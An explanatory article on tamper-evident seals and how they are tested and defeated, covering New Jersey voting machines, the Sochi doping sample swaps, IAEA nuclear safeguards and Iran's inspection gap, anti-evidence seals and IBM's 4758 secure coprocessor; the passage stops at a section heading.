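Avi Rubin, a computer security expert, experimented with the tamper-evident tape on voting machines and came to believe he could tell when someone had peeled it off, though only "with great effort and concentration". Princeton CITP's *Unpeeling the mystique of tamper-indicating seals* quotes him as adding that the election judges he watched did not take that kind of care each time.

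This advice is plausible, but there is little experimental evidence for how much any of it helps. The clay trials could have measured the value of a reference sample, because some volunteers kept the genuine impression and others did not, but Johnston's summary gives only one average for all the trials. A better experiment would give inspectors the same mixture of attacked and untouched seals with and without each aid, and count both missed attacks and false alarms.

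### The Sochi sample bottles

Anti-doping officials divide an athlete's urine between two sealed bottles, A and B. The laboratory tests the A bottle and keeps the B bottle closed in case the athlete disputes the result. The cap is meant to lock so that nobody can remove it without breaking it. The system depends on this because the B sample protects against cheating by either the laboratory or the athlete.

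In May 2016 Grigory Rodchenkov, a former director of Moscow's anti-doping laboratory, said publicly that Russia had covertly opened these bottles at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) appointed a law professor, Richard McLaren, to investigate. He reported two months later that the Sochi laboratory had swapped samples so that doped Russian athletes could compete, and that Russia's Ministry of Sport had directed the scheme with the active help of the FSB, the state security service. WADA published these key findings in *The Independent Person Reports* (2018).

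*The Independent Person 2nd Report* (McLaren, 2016) describes the operation in more detail, relying heavily on Rodchenkov's account. Before the Games, officials collected clean urine from a list of protected athletes, and the FSB stored it in freezers next to the laboratory. During the Games, athletes photographed their doping control forms and sent the pictures to an official, who could match names to the anonymous sample numbers. After the foreign staff left for the night, a laboratory employee passed the bottles through a hole into a room outside the secure area. There the team replaced the urine with clean urine and adjusted its density to match the form. An FSB officer posing as a maintenance engineer moved the clean samples in and out of the building.

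Besides opening the caps, the scheme required a store of clean urine, advance information and the cooperation of the people who handled the bottles. A seal provides little protection when the staff responsible for noticing a problem are taking part in the fraud. The Moscow laboratory had often avoided the seals altogether by reporting positive samples as negative. But another laboratory could later retest the urine and expose a false report, so the bottles had to contain clean urine and look untouched.

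McLaren did not know exactly how the FSB removed the caps when he wrote his first report. His forensic expert showed that the caps could be removed and that doing so left scratches and marks inside them, visible only under a microscope. The attack would fool a routine inspection, but it falls short of type 4 on the Los Alamos scale because forensic examination can reveal it. Nobody carried out that examination until an insider explained what to look for, more than two years after the Games.

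#### The forensic evidence

By December 2016 the expert had examined 96 B bottles from protected athletes at the Olympics and 21 from the Paralympics. McLaren writes in one passage of his report that all of them had marks indicating tampering, but in another that 18 of the 21 Paralympic caps had marks and that urine sediment made the other three impossible to examine. The second account is more specific and probably safer to use.

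Marks on nearly every suspect bottle are weaker evidence of tampering if ordinary handling can also cause them, since they would then appear on bottles nobody had tampered with. The investigation therefore also needed evidence from the urine.

A London laboratory measured the salt in 96 samples, and a kidney specialist reviewed the results. He judged that six samples had more salt than a human body could produce and two had too little. This fits Rodchenkov's statement that he added salt or water to match the density on the form. All eight bottles had marked caps, but so did all the other Olympic bottles in the group, so the marks do little to confirm the salt findings. The salt readings are strong evidence without the marks, because scratching a cap does not change the urine in the bottle.

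DNA tests could not detect most of the swaps, because the replacement urine came from the same athlete. McLaren therefore looked at 12 athletes who had joined the protected list late and might not have had enough clean urine in storage. Samples from two of them, both female ice hockey players, contained male DNA.

The best check on the cap marks came from a different set of bottles. WADA had seized samples from the Moscow laboratory in December 2014, days after an FSB team came to remove caps there. McLaren's expert examined 26 bottles from Rodchenkov's list of samples Rodchenkov knew were positive, and found marks on 25. Rodchenkov had separately said the remaining bottle was never swapped, which the expert did not know when he reported that it had no marks. One bottle is a very small control group, but marks on it would have contradicted Rodchenkov's account. Eight of the seized samples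 also had DNA inconsistencies. McLaren wanted to examine more than 300 other samples still in Moscow, but the Russian investigators who controlled them did not release them.

#### How far people contested it

Critics focused on the scratches. TASS, the Russian news agency, reported a Russian expert's view that the marks could have a cause other than sample swapping. The Citizens Commission, a wiki that collects criticism of the investigation, points out that the first report rested on 11 bottles, all of them marked, and cites the manufacturer's statement that it did not know what test methods McLaren had used. These are fair questions about the first report, which gave few details, but they don't explain the impossible salt levels or the male DNA.

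McLaren replied that nobody had refuted his findings. He cited a ruling made during the 2016 Rio Olympics, in which an arbitration panel said his evidence "stands uncontradicted". The Russian Paralympic Committee had chosen not to cross-examine him and presented no evidence of its own, so the panel did not have to decide between competing forensic experts.

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) ran its own study, summarised in *Forensic analysis of Sochi samples* (IOC, 2017). *Summary of the methodology development and the results obtained* (Champod, 2017) describes the study's method, which forensic scientists at the University of Lausanne developed with the Swiss anti-doping laboratory, and its use on 127 bottles. The IOC then sanctioned some Russian athletes. In February 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport decided appeals from 39 of them. It found the evidence insufficient in 28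 cases and upheld a doping violation in the other 11. The court said it was judging individual athletes, not whether there had been an organised scheme.

Marks on the cap of a sample bottle may show that someone opened it, but not who did or whether the athlete knew. An investigator can therefore be confident that a group of seals failed and still be unable to prove a case against a particular person. This matters for any agreement that is meant to penalize broken seals.

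### Seals on New Jersey's voting machines

The New Jersey case is useful because a court made the state explain and defend the seals on its electronic voting machines between 2008 and 2010, though no tampering was proven. Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton University, was an expert witness for the people suing the state over the machines, and he describes the case in *Security Seals on Voting Machines* (Appel, 2011).

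The voting machines kept no paper record that voters could check. Someone could change how a machine counted votes by replacing a chip inside it, which Appel could do in under seven minutes if no seals were in the way. The machines stood unattended in schools, churches and fire stations for days before and after an election. The state planned to protect them mainly with seals.

#### What officials checked

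Until 2008, the voting machines Appel examined had no seal on the cover over the chips. A plastic strap secured the cartridge that stored the votes, and on election night pollworkers were supposed to cut off the strap and write its serial number on a form. *Seals on NJ voting machines, 2004-2008* recounts how a colleague of Appel's obtained dozens of the completed forms through an open-records request. In a sample of 50 from the February 2008 primary, only half had a seal number in the space provided. The others were blank or had the voting machine's number instead.

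Appel and other observers watched five precincts close in November 2008. In about half of them, the pollworkers did not know what to do with the seals, and in two they left the seals on the floor. The pollworkers were members of the public with two hours of training on running a polling place, and the counties paid them $200 for a 15-hour day. The manuals Appel saw from three counties did not explain what the seals were for or how to inspect them. Pollworkers also had no list of the correct seal numbers, so even a careful pollworker could not have noticed a substitute. No county clerk refused to certify an election because seal numbers were missing.

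The sample is small, with only fifty forms and five precincts from a single year. But even if the true share of missing numbers was one in four, the paperwork would have been unlikely to expose an intruder who replaced a strap.

#### What Appel and Johnston defeated

New Jersey added more seals to its voting machines when the judge asked how the state would protect them in the November 2008 election, according to Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, October-December 2008*. Appel, who had read about defeating seals but had never tried it, obtained samples and found ways to defeat each type with ordinary tools. One seal took him 50 seconds on his first attempt on a real machine, and another took about two minutes.

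The state dropped those seals in December and proposed a new set. Appel spent about two days designing and making tools in his basement workshop, then removed and replaced every seal in front of the judge. He says this took less than 45 minutes, including the seven minutes he would have needed without any seals. The judge's written opinion gives the time as two hours and 45 minutes, which Appel calls a mistake.

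Appel also handed the judge two seals, one of which he had attacked, and she said she could see no difference. After he explained the method, she could see two small holes. Appel thought that someone checking the seals with a bar-code reader would be unlikely to notice them without special training. The judge was untrained, as most pollworkers are, but she had good light and knew that one of the two seals was suspect, so a pollworker at the end of a 15-hour day would probably have done worse.

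The state's next proposal, in March 2009, used six kinds of seal in nine places on each machine. Johnston testified for the plaintiffs and demonstrated in court that all of them could be defeated. He said that he had never seen more than three seals on one system, even in nuclear safeguards, and that using so many would reduce security because inspectors could not concentrate on any one for long. His group had also found a way to replace the chips without removing the cover, which would bypass the seals on it.

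One of the new adhesive seals had the opposite problem. The state's director of elections ruined nine in a row before he managed to apply one, and even the successfully applied seals had gaps that looked like signs of tampering. If every seal looks suspicious when it is first applied, inspectors will soon learn to ignore those signs.

Appel's evidence is limited because he worked for one side of a lawsuit and nobody tested his attacks on inspectors trained to detect them. New Jersey had no such inspectors at the time, though, so his test was more realistic than one with trained inspectors would have been.

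#### How the state responded

In February 2010 the judge ordered the state to write a protocol for using the seals, with a training curriculum and rules for recording serial numbers. She gave it until July 6. The state missed the deadline. Later that month it submitted a plan to choose a training company, along with what Appel describes as something like a draft table of contents for a protocol. It apparently had not yet chosen the seals. It submitted another protocol in September, after the plaintiffs complained.

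Between September 2008 and August 2009, the state announced one new set of seals after another, although its records and training were at least as weak as the hardware. Buying new seals was easier than setting up a working inspection system, which would have required thousands of temporary workers to learn what to look for. Even a protocol for using the seals would not have stopped maintenance staff from replacing a chip, because they had to open the cover about once a year to change the batteries.

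Appel (2011), in *Why seals can't secure elections*, argues that in an election the public also needs to be able to trust the seals. He says party representatives and ordinary citizens would have to be trained to spot tampering and be free to debate whether the seals work. He knew of no place that had tried this. Someone can also abuse the system by simply cutting the seals to cast doubt on an honest result.

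### Why cases do not give a rate

An intruder who defeats a seal perfectly leaves nothing to investigate, so a collection of known cases will always miss the most successful attacks. The Sochi tampering became known because a participant talked, and his account led to the forensic work. The weaknesses in New Jersey's seals became public through a lawsuit, and it is unknown whether anyone ever exploited them.

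If attackers defeat N seals and each defeat has a probability p of being discovered, the expected number of known cases is N × p. Ten known cases could mean ten defeats that were all discovered, or 1,000 defeats that each had a 1% chance of discovery. Nobody knows p for seals in normal use, and the experiments can't measure it because test inspectors are unusually suspicious. The probability also varies, depending on whether someone has a reason to look again.

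For the same reason, a seal with no recorded defeats may be secure, rarely attacked, or badly inspected. An agency could learn more by choosing used seals at random and sending them for forensic examination. The share with signs of tampering, after allowing for false alarms, would give only a minimum defeat rate, because forensic examination would miss any type 4 defeats.

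## Seals in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out checks, known as safeguards, on whether countries keep their promise to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. The IAEA reports more than 3,000 field verification activities at over 1,300 sites in 2024, so inspectors are away from most sites most of the time. Before leaving a site, they often seal what they have measured. If the seal is intact when they return, they can assume the contents are unchanged without measuring everything again. Inspectors call this unbroken assurance "continuity of knowledge".

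### The life of a metal cup seal

The agency's best-known seal is a coin-sized copper and brass capsule that closes around the ends of a wire loop. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), the seal is a modified version of one from the US Internal Revenue Service, and the agency began using it in 1966.

Heidi Smartt, who develops seals at Sandia, told the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International that before a seal goes into the field, staff scratch and solder the inside and keep a picture of it at headquarters in Vienna. Each seal has a number, and the marks also identify it because they are random. A counterfeit would need the same scratches in the same places, on a surface that nobody can see while the seal is closed.

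At the site, the inspector passes a wire around the item to be sealed, threads it through the seal and snaps the cap onto the base. The seal might close a container of uranium, a hatch to a room or the housing of one of the agency's cameras. It stays in place for months or years. When the inspector returns, he checks the wire and the enclosure for signs of tampering, cuts the wire, and takes it and the seal back to Vienna, as Wagman describes in *Small device, big effect*. He fits a new seal if the contents are to stay closed.

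At headquarters, staff open the old seal and compare its inside with the original picture. They also handle it and look for anything suspicious, a check Smartt calls relatively subjective. The metal costs about a dollar, but examining the seals takes up about two staff members' time.

This is a much more thorough inspection than most seals get. On the Los Alamos scale, an attack would have to be at least type 3 to go undetected, because the examiner looks inside the seal as well as outside. The examination happens outside the inspected country, where its government cannot interfere. But the inspector leaves the site without knowing whether the seal was genuine, so he can't follow up a bad result on the spot.

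### How many seals the agency uses

The IAEA verified over 17,000 passive seals in 2021, according to Wagman. Another IAEA article gives 27,900 seals for the same year but doesn't limit the figure to passive ones, so it probably includes other types. According to Sandia's overview, the agency uses about 18,000 cup seals and 12,000 adhesive labels a year, plus a few thousand fibre-optic and electronic seals. The adhesive labels stay on for a day or less.

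Two people examining 17,000 seals in 220 working days would have about 12 minutes for each. This estimate is rough, since the staffing figure is approximate and some of the 17,000 may not have been cup seals, but it suggests that headquarters gives most seals a careful look rather than a full forensic examination.

### What the Los Alamos figures say about the IAEA

The Los Alamos team defeated 244 seal designs, 46 of which were in use for nuclear safeguards, but most of those 46 were probably not IAEA seals. Sandia's overview describes only eleven kinds of seal for the agency's work, some for special purposes or not yet established. *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards* (Johnston and Maerli, 2003) points out that the US government also uses "safeguards" loosely for the protection of its own nuclear stores. Many of the 46 may therefore have been used on those stores.

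The figure also doesn't show how many of the 46 defeats would go undetected in an examination in Vienna. An attack that a guard at a vault door would miss could be detected when someone opens the seal and compares the scratches.

The figure does show that nuclear organisations had chosen seals that one practised person could open and restore with simple tools. A seal's use in a nuclear facility is therefore poor evidence of its strength. In *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, Johnston (2001) thought that few seals had been designed for disarmament.

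Johnston and the Norwegian nuclear non-proliferation researcher Maerli also criticised the IAEA's habit of adopting American seals designed for domestic use. Staff at US national laboratories said they had modified the seals for the agency before it adopted them. But Johnston's team examined the modified versions, including the cup seal, and found the changes very minor.

### The host state as adversary

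The owner of a domestic nuclear storage site uses seals to catch thieves and dishonest employees. The owner controls the building, employs the guards and can keep the security arrangements secret. An IAEA inspector has none of these advantages. The suspected cheater is the inspected country, and Johnston and Maerli argue that this changes the problem so much that equipment made for domestic security may not be good enough for safeguards.

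The host state owns the nuclear material and the building, so it has long periods alone with the seals. Its fences and guards keep strangers out, but they could also help it hide a violation. Johnston and Maerli were dismayed by a suggestion that inspectors could rely on existing fences at Russian nuclear sites, since the Russians were the ones being inspected.

The staff are on the host state's side too. An employee who steals from a domestic store betrays his employer, but one who helps his government deceive inspectors is probably following orders, may consider it patriotic, and runs little risk of prison. The state may escape serious punishment by stalling, bargaining or promising to behave better.

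Inspectors can't keep their equipment secret, because the host has legitimate worries about safety and espionage and can insist on understanding and approving any device that enters its facilities. It may also refuse to let foreigners touch its containers, in which case its own staff fit the seals while inspectors watch. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators*, a Sandia paper, describes a compromise in which the IAEA lets facility operators apply seals or remove them, but not both. Sandia was looking for a way to relax this rule because a planned Swedish repository for spent fuel would need seals fitted and removed almost daily for decades.

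A state also has more people and money than a burglar, by a factor of a million to a billion on Johnston and Maerli's estimate. It can hire experts in covert entry, electronics and nuclear instruments, so the Los Alamos results understate what it could do. A state can also take its time. White, Parada and colleagues (2024) warn in *Puck Passive Loop Seal* that the longer a design is in use, the more time an adversary has to exploit any weakness he discovers. The cup seal has been in use for 60 years.

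The estimate of a million to a billion compares budgets and headcounts, but a bigger budget doesn't make an attack proportionally harder to detect. If a seal can be defeated with five dollars' worth of tools, a state gains little from its extra billions. Its resources matter more when the attack has to survive a laboratory examination. Johnston and Maerli don't estimate how often a state's attack would survive one.

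A larger operation is also harder to keep secret. A participant in Russia's Sochi scheme revealed it, and a government that secretly opens nuclear containers has to trust the people involved to stay silent for as long as the secret matters.

### The rest of the safeguards system

A state that defeats a seal still has to hide the missing material. Material accounting is the main obstacle because it doesn't depend on the seal. Nuclear Engineering International describes three levels of checking. Inspectors first look for missing items. To detect partial removals, they then weigh items or measure their radiation, with an uncertainty of about 1 to 10%. For smaller discrepancies, they send samples to a laboratory, which can measure them to within about 0.1 to 1%.

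If someone takes uranium from a container and replaces the seal perfectly, a later measurement may still show the loss. However, seals save effort by letting inspectors skip repeat measurements. If inspectors never remeasure containers whose seals look intact, accounting can't reveal the theft. Remeasuring a random few would preserve some of the protection. Small thefts from a large stock would still be hard to detect, since a 1% measurement error on a tonne of material is 10 kilograms.

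Cameras record what happens between inspectors' visits. Sandia's overview recommends taking pictures at intervals shorter than the minimum time needed to remove the material, and describes cameras as most effective in storage areas with little other activity. But Johnston and Maerli point out that the cameras are installed in the host's facility, and they wrote in 2003 that protecting them from tampering was a largely unsolved problem. The IAEA uses seals to protect its cameras, so someone who can defeat the seal on a camera housing may also be able to disable the camera.

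Sandia prefers equipment that digitally signs its data at the source. If a camera signs each image, inspectors can detect any change made to it on its way to Vienna. The host could still try to stage a misleading scene in front of the lens, so inspectors also need to check the camera's position and surroundings.

Unannounced inspections give the host less time to prepare. ABACC, the joint nuclear inspectorate of Brazil and Argentina, uses them, but up to two hours may pass between the announcement and the inspectors' arrival at the inspection location. That is ample time to defeat a typical seal, so ABACC covers the delay with cameras that take pictures at short intervals. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) also calls better randomisation key to effective safeguards.

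An intruder may try to bypass the seal by making a hole elsewhere in the container and repairing it. Sandia's overview describes the container as just as important as its seal, but still given too little attention. The facility usually chooses the container, so inspectors have to verify one they didn't design and don't own. The agency has begun to use lasers for this, and in 2024 its inspectors verified spent-fuel casks in Canada with a laser mapping system. By the end of that year, it had also installed laser curtains, which detect entry into a storage area, at five facilities in four countries.

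The IAEA describes its seals as "very efficient in deterring unauthorized access" but gives no measurement of this. Deterrence is hard to measure because a state that leaves a seal alone may never have wanted to open it.

Imperfect seals could still deter cheating. Suppose a state needs to open 20 containers, and inspectors have a 5% chance of noticing each defeated seal. If the chances are independent, the state has a 64% chance of getting caught at least once. The calculation fails if the state has found an attack that the agency cannot detect, because it can use the same attack on all 20 seals. A high chance of detection also won't deter a government that expects no serious penalty.

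### Whether a state has secretly defeated an IAEA seal

Johnston and Maerli base their case on what a host state could do, and cite no example of a state covertly opening and restoring an IAEA seal. It is slightly reassuring that a critical article on the subject gives no example, but a perfect defeat would go undetected and so would not be reported.

A defeat that leaves some evidence might also not become public. Accusing a government can cause an international dispute, so Johnston and Maerli expect the agency to need clearer evidence than a domestic security manager would. A few odd scratches on a returned seal might not be enough. An annual count of the seals that headquarters found suspicious, with an explanation of how it resolved each case, would be more informative than a list of proven defeats.

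### Replacing the cup seal

The IAEA asked for ideas for a better passive seal in 2020, when it was distributing and verifying over 15,000 cup seals a year. It wanted inspectors to be able to authenticate a seal on the spot, without breaking it, and to see signs of tampering more easily (IAEA, *Safeguarding the Future*). Its staff had to balance security with cost and ease of use, and to replace a device that had become "ingrained into the culture of Safeguards" (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021, *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use*).

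The agency itself designed the replacement, the field-verifiable passive seal. It is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, has unique patterns etched into its surfaces, and needs no tools, battery or maintenance. The inspector fits it and takes three reference photographs with a special reader, which sends them to headquarters. On the next visit, the inspector photographs the seal again and compares the new pictures with the originals. The reader also records who fitted and checked the seal, and where and when they did so. Staff previously had to track this by hand.

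This lets the inspector make the before-and-after comparison that Johnston recommended for other seals, and get the result while still at the site. An IAEA information security officer on the project team said the reader makes tampering "immediately obvious", but confirming that would require blind tests with skilfully attacked seals.

The change also moves the examination from a laboratory in Vienna to a building owned by the host. Field inspectors have less time than laboratory staff, and they may trust the reader too much, as Johnston found with electronic seals. The reader also becomes a target, so inspectors should keep it with them. Johnston and Maerli criticised the agency for leaving verification equipment unattended at inspected sites. The agency could reduce these risks by still bringing a random share of the new seals back to headquarters and opening them.

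The IAEA planned to expand its use of the new seal from 2023. In August 2025 it reported that it was still "gradually" replacing the old one, so a state could still face either design. The agency was also introducing a new electronic seal and had put it in eight facilities in four countries. According to Nuclear Engineering International, electronic seals can cost a few thousand dollars each, which makes them expensive to use on every container.

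#### Sandia's colour-changing seal

Sandia developed a different seal, the Puck, using the IAEA's requirements as a guide, though the agency is not a customer. The Puck is a version of the "bruising" technology mentioned earlier. It is a transparent plastic disc, 30 millimetres across, filled with small pieces of coloured water beads, whose random arrangement identifies each seal. The beads contain L-DOPA, a chemical that darkens when it reacts with oxygen. If someone drills into the disc or pulls out the wire, air gets in and the contents irreversibly turn black.

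White and colleagues built 83 Pucks for testing. Five turned dark without any tampering, one when the team took it out of its oxygen-free chamber and four when they inserted the wires. The discs withstood falls of three metres and a force of 350 pounds. Seals that had darkened slightly in the heat still turned black within two hours after the team drilled into them.

The main problem was ageing. The wire passes through soft plugs that slowly let in air, and after three or four months at room temperature some Pucks looked dark enough for an inspector to suspect tampering. Only discs without plugs avoided this, but they can't hold a wire loop. White (2024), in the slides for *Puck Passive Loop Seal*, reports about 20 false alarms among 70 seals (29%) after 128 days. The study mixed experimental designs, so the rate for a finished product could differ. But a rate anywhere near 29% would make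 the seal unusable for the IAEA, which may leave seals in place for years and could face thousands of false alarms.

The Puck results also provide little evidence about how well the seal resists a skilled attacker. White and colleagues simulated tampering by drilling holes and removing wires, and the seal reacted to this obvious damage. They report no attempt to open a seal without triggering the colour change or to pass off a counterfeit, so the tests don't show whether an intruder could avoid or conceal the reaction.

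*Puck and Puck/SAW Loop Seals (Final Report)* (Smartt, 2025) also describes a version that Sandia developed with Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It adds a chip that can monitor the wire and identify the seal to an electronic reader some distance away. The labs intended it for dry stores of spent nuclear fuel, where inspectors have many containers to check and receive a radiation dose as they work.

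### Testing a seal while designing it

The IAEA deploys a seal only after it has passed a vulnerability assessment and received other approvals. If assessors find a serious flaw in a finished seal, its designers may have to start again or abandon it. *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (2010), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes how to reduce that risk by having assessors work with the designers from the beginning. The General Physics Institute in Moscow first suggested the idea in 1998.

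The agency obtained an improved adhesive label, the VOID-3, through this process. Early assessment adds to the initial cost and delays deployment, but changing a drawing is cheaper than changing a production line. The assessment doesn't show how well the VOID-3 would withstand a state's best attack.

Assessors who help design a seal can remove many weaknesses early, but they may come to share the designers' assumptions. So a second team with no part in the design should attack the final version.

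### Iran since June 2025

A seal is useful only if an inspector can reach it. Before June 2025, the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily. Then Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites during a 12-day war, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn’t been able to verify Iran’s stockpile of near-weapons grade* (2025), Iran later let inspectors into some undamaged facilities, including the Bushehr power plant and the Tehran Research Reactor, but not into the bombed sites.

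The agency's greatest concern is 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reports that the agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of such material. By November 2026 inspectors had gone about 17 months without checking the uranium.

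In September 2025 the IAEA reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's uranium stocks. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025), the agency had already lost track of the production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and said it would not be able to restore that knowledge. Uranium is easier to account for after a gap because inspectors can measure whatever Iran shows them and compare it with the old total. They can't count centrifuges that Iran made during the gap and doesn't declare.

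The agency asked Iran for a special report on its uranium and warned in January 2026 that, without declarations and access, it could not rule out diversion, as the IAEA (2026) records. Iran replied that acts of aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". A second war began at the end of February. In June the agency called verification of the uranium "long overdue according to standard safeguards practice", a phrase quoted in Financial Express' *Where is Iran’s enriched uranium?*

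In a report on 13 November 2026, Grossi wrote that the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency also did not know where about 8,600 kilograms of lower-enriched uranium was. Nor did it know the exact location of a declared enrichment plant at Isfahan, as The Times of Israel reports in *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

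The agency can't tell whether any seals at the bombed sites are intact, broken or buried under rubble, so even a perfect seal would provide no assurance today. Satellite images are a poor substitute for inspections. They showed vehicles near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but the agency could not confirm the purpose of activity at Iran's enrichment sites without going there.

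None of this proves that Iran moved its uranium or tampered with a seal. In June 2026 Grossi described a "widespread impression" that the stock was still where it had been before the strikes. But a state that could keep inspectors out for long enough could cheat without defeating any seals. The drawback for the state is that everyone can see it refusing access. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, but two months later inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites.

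Remote monitoring can sometimes cover a gap in inspections. The agency reported in 2025 that cameras, unattended instruments and remote data collection had helped it maintain continuity of knowledge at sites that inspectors had trouble reaching, particularly in Ukraine. Remote monitoring works only while the equipment has power and a connection, and a host state that refuses inspections can cut off both.

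## Enclosures that erase a secret when opened

Roger Johnston proposed anti-evidence seals, which erase a stored secret when opened, because an intruder can easily hide or replace the evidence of tampering in an ordinary seal before anyone inspects it. To hide the opening of an anti-evidence seal, an intruder would have to restore a secret that he never knew and that the seal no longer holds.

Hardware security modules, the boxes that protect banking keys, rely on the same principle. Laboratories have attacked some of these modules much harder than anyone normally attacks a seal, so the modules offer the best evidence of how well the principle works.

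### The Time Trap

Johnston's team devised more than 20 seals based at least partly on this idea but had money to develop only four beyond the proof-of-principle stage. One of the four, the Time Trap, is a small circuit with a clock, a light sensor and a display. It contains about $8 worth of parts and sits inside the container. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Anti-Evidence Seals* (2006) describes how it works:

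1. The user presses a button, and the seal picks a secret key between 1 and 65,535 based on the exact microsecond of the press. The user writes the key down and closes the seal inside the container.
2. Every minute, the seal combines the key with the time to calculate a short code, known as a hash, from which it is hard to work backwards to the key. The display stays blank.
3. When someone opens the container, the seal erases the key within microseconds and parts of the program that calculates the codes within milliseconds. It then permanently displays the time of opening and the code for that minute.
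4. The inspector checks that the displayed time is the present time and that the code is right for that time and key.

The seal doesn't need to identify who opened the container. An intruder has to open it before the inspector does, so the display freezes at the wrong time. He can replace the seal with a counterfeit that later shows the right time, but the counterfeit also has to show the right code, which he can't calculate without the key.

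Johnston illustrates the calculation with a simplified version that uses a one-letter code. Suppose the key is 97,216 and someone opens the container at 10:30. The seal divides 97,216 by 1030 and drops the fraction, which gives 94. It then subtracts 26 until the result is 26 or less, which gives 16, and displays the sixteenth letter, P. If the inspector arrives at 16:00, the same steps give 8, so the right letter is H. The intruder has seen the P but can't work out the H without the key.

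The inspector can report the time and code to headquarters over an ordinary telephone line. An eavesdropper gains nothing, because the seal picks a new key for its next use. Johnston thought an inspected country would be tempted to claim that a forklift had accidentally crashed into the seal, and hiding the seal inside the container also removes that excuse.

The clocks have to agree, though, because if they could be a minute apart, an intruder might open the container just before the inspector does and pass that off as the inspector's opening. Johnston's solution is to guard the container on arrival for a period equal to the possible clock error, typically less than a minute.

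### The odds of guessing the secret

A two-byte secret has 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible values, so an intruder who guesses has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right. With four bytes, the chance falls to about 1 in 4.3 billion. The intruder gets only one guess per seal, because the inspector treats a wrong answer as evidence of tampering.

Those are Johnston's figures for anti-evidence in general. His prototypes fall well short of them because a person has to read the result. The Time Trap's key is almost exactly two bytes long, but an intruder needs to guess only the two letters on the display. Each comes from a set of 13 that the team chose because they look and sound distinct, so the chance of guessing both is 1 in 169, or 0.6%. For a cheaper prototype with five lights and five buttons, the intruder's chance is 1 in 25.

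Such odds might deter a thief who wants one particular cargo, but a smuggler who can tolerate losing some shipments may accept them. If he opens ten containers and guesses each time, he has about a 6% chance of getting at least one past the Time Trap, and about a one-in-three chance with the five-light seal. A longer code would reduce these chances, at some extra cost.

An intruder who knows the algorithm and sees the frozen display still can't tell which key was used. On average, about 400 keys produce the same two letters at a given time, and those keys lead to many different codes for any later minute.

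These odds all assume that the seal detects the opening. An intruder who gets in without triggering a sensor leaves the secret intact and doesn't need to guess it. The quality of the sensors therefore matters more than the length of the secret.

### Johnston's own list of problems

Johnston and Warner include "sneaking past the sensors" in a list of the problems with anti-evidence seals. A light sensor works only in a container that is dark inside. The Time Trap can take up to 14 additional sensors, such as ones for motion, tilt or magnetic fields, and it polls them in an unpredictable order. But the designer has to choose the sensors, and each one adds a possible source of false alarms. Johnston and Warner give no false alarm rate and list it as an open question, along with reliability.

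Battery life is another problem, since a seal with a flat battery loses its secret without any tampering. Users also have to keep the keys or passwords secret until the inspection, which is more work than most do now. Johnston and Warner add that their prototypes may not be the best way to build such a seal. The first problem they list is that nobody is interested in better seals.

Los Alamos National Laboratory rated the Time Trap's security "high" and that of conventional seals "low", but its comparison includes no results from attacks on the prototypes. Johnston dismissed vulnerability assessments that found no weaknesses in other people's products, so his team's rating of its own seal deserves the same caution.

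The idea also works for live monitoring. An intruder can often silence a burglar alarm by blocking its signal. Johnston and Warner instead propose a device that signals that all is well by occasionally sending a value only the owner can predict. If the value is wrong or doesn't arrive, the owner knows that something has happened. Hardware security modules can give similar reassurance, because a module that still has its secret key can prove it remotely.

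### IBM's coprocessor

In *Can't touch this*, Götte and Scheuermann define a hardware security module as a computer that constantly monitors itself for physical attacks and destroys its stored data if someone tampers with it. It protects a whole circuit board, whereas a smartcard protects a single chip.

IBM's 4758, a card that plugged into an ordinary computer, went on sale in August 1997. It had a 486 processor, 4 megabytes of working memory and only 8.5 kilobytes of battery-backed memory for its secrets. The card could protect much more data than that by encrypting other files and keeping only their key in the battery-backed memory, so that erasing the key would make all the files unreadable.

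*Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith and Weingart, 1998) describes a card designed to detect intruders. The designers wrapped its circuit, like a gift, in flexible sheets carrying several layers of fine conductors. A monitoring circuit checked these layers for breaks, short circuits, contact between layers and changes in conductivity. The only cable came out between the folds, because an ordinary connector would have left a gap. The designers then enclosed the package in hard resin and a grounded metal shield. The conductors were non-metallic and closely resembled the resin physically and chemically, which made it hard to find them or to remove the resin without damaging them.

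#### Erasing the key

The card kept its secrets in static memory, which needs power to hold data. When the monitoring circuit detected tampering, it cut the memory's power and connected the supply line to ground. It also isolated the memory's other lines so no current could leak in through them. This was faster and simpler than having the processor overwrite the data, and it worked even if the processor had stopped. The monitoring circuit ran on the same battery as the memory, so it stayed on when the computer was off.

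Low temperatures and ionizing radiation can both make memory retain its data after it loses power, so the card had sensors for each and erased its secrets before conditions became unsafe. Storing the same value for a long time can also leave a lasting imprint in the memory, which the card's software was designed to avoid.

Other sensors guarded against attempts to make the card malfunction. The card held its processor in reset while the supply voltage was too low, and treated too high a voltage as tampering. If the temperature rose above the processor's operating limit, the card stopped the processor, and if it rose above the higher limit for safe storage, the card erased the secrets. This design avoided some false alarms because the card treated a condition as tampering only if it threatened the secrets or went beyond what normal use could explain.

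#### Proving that nobody has opened the card

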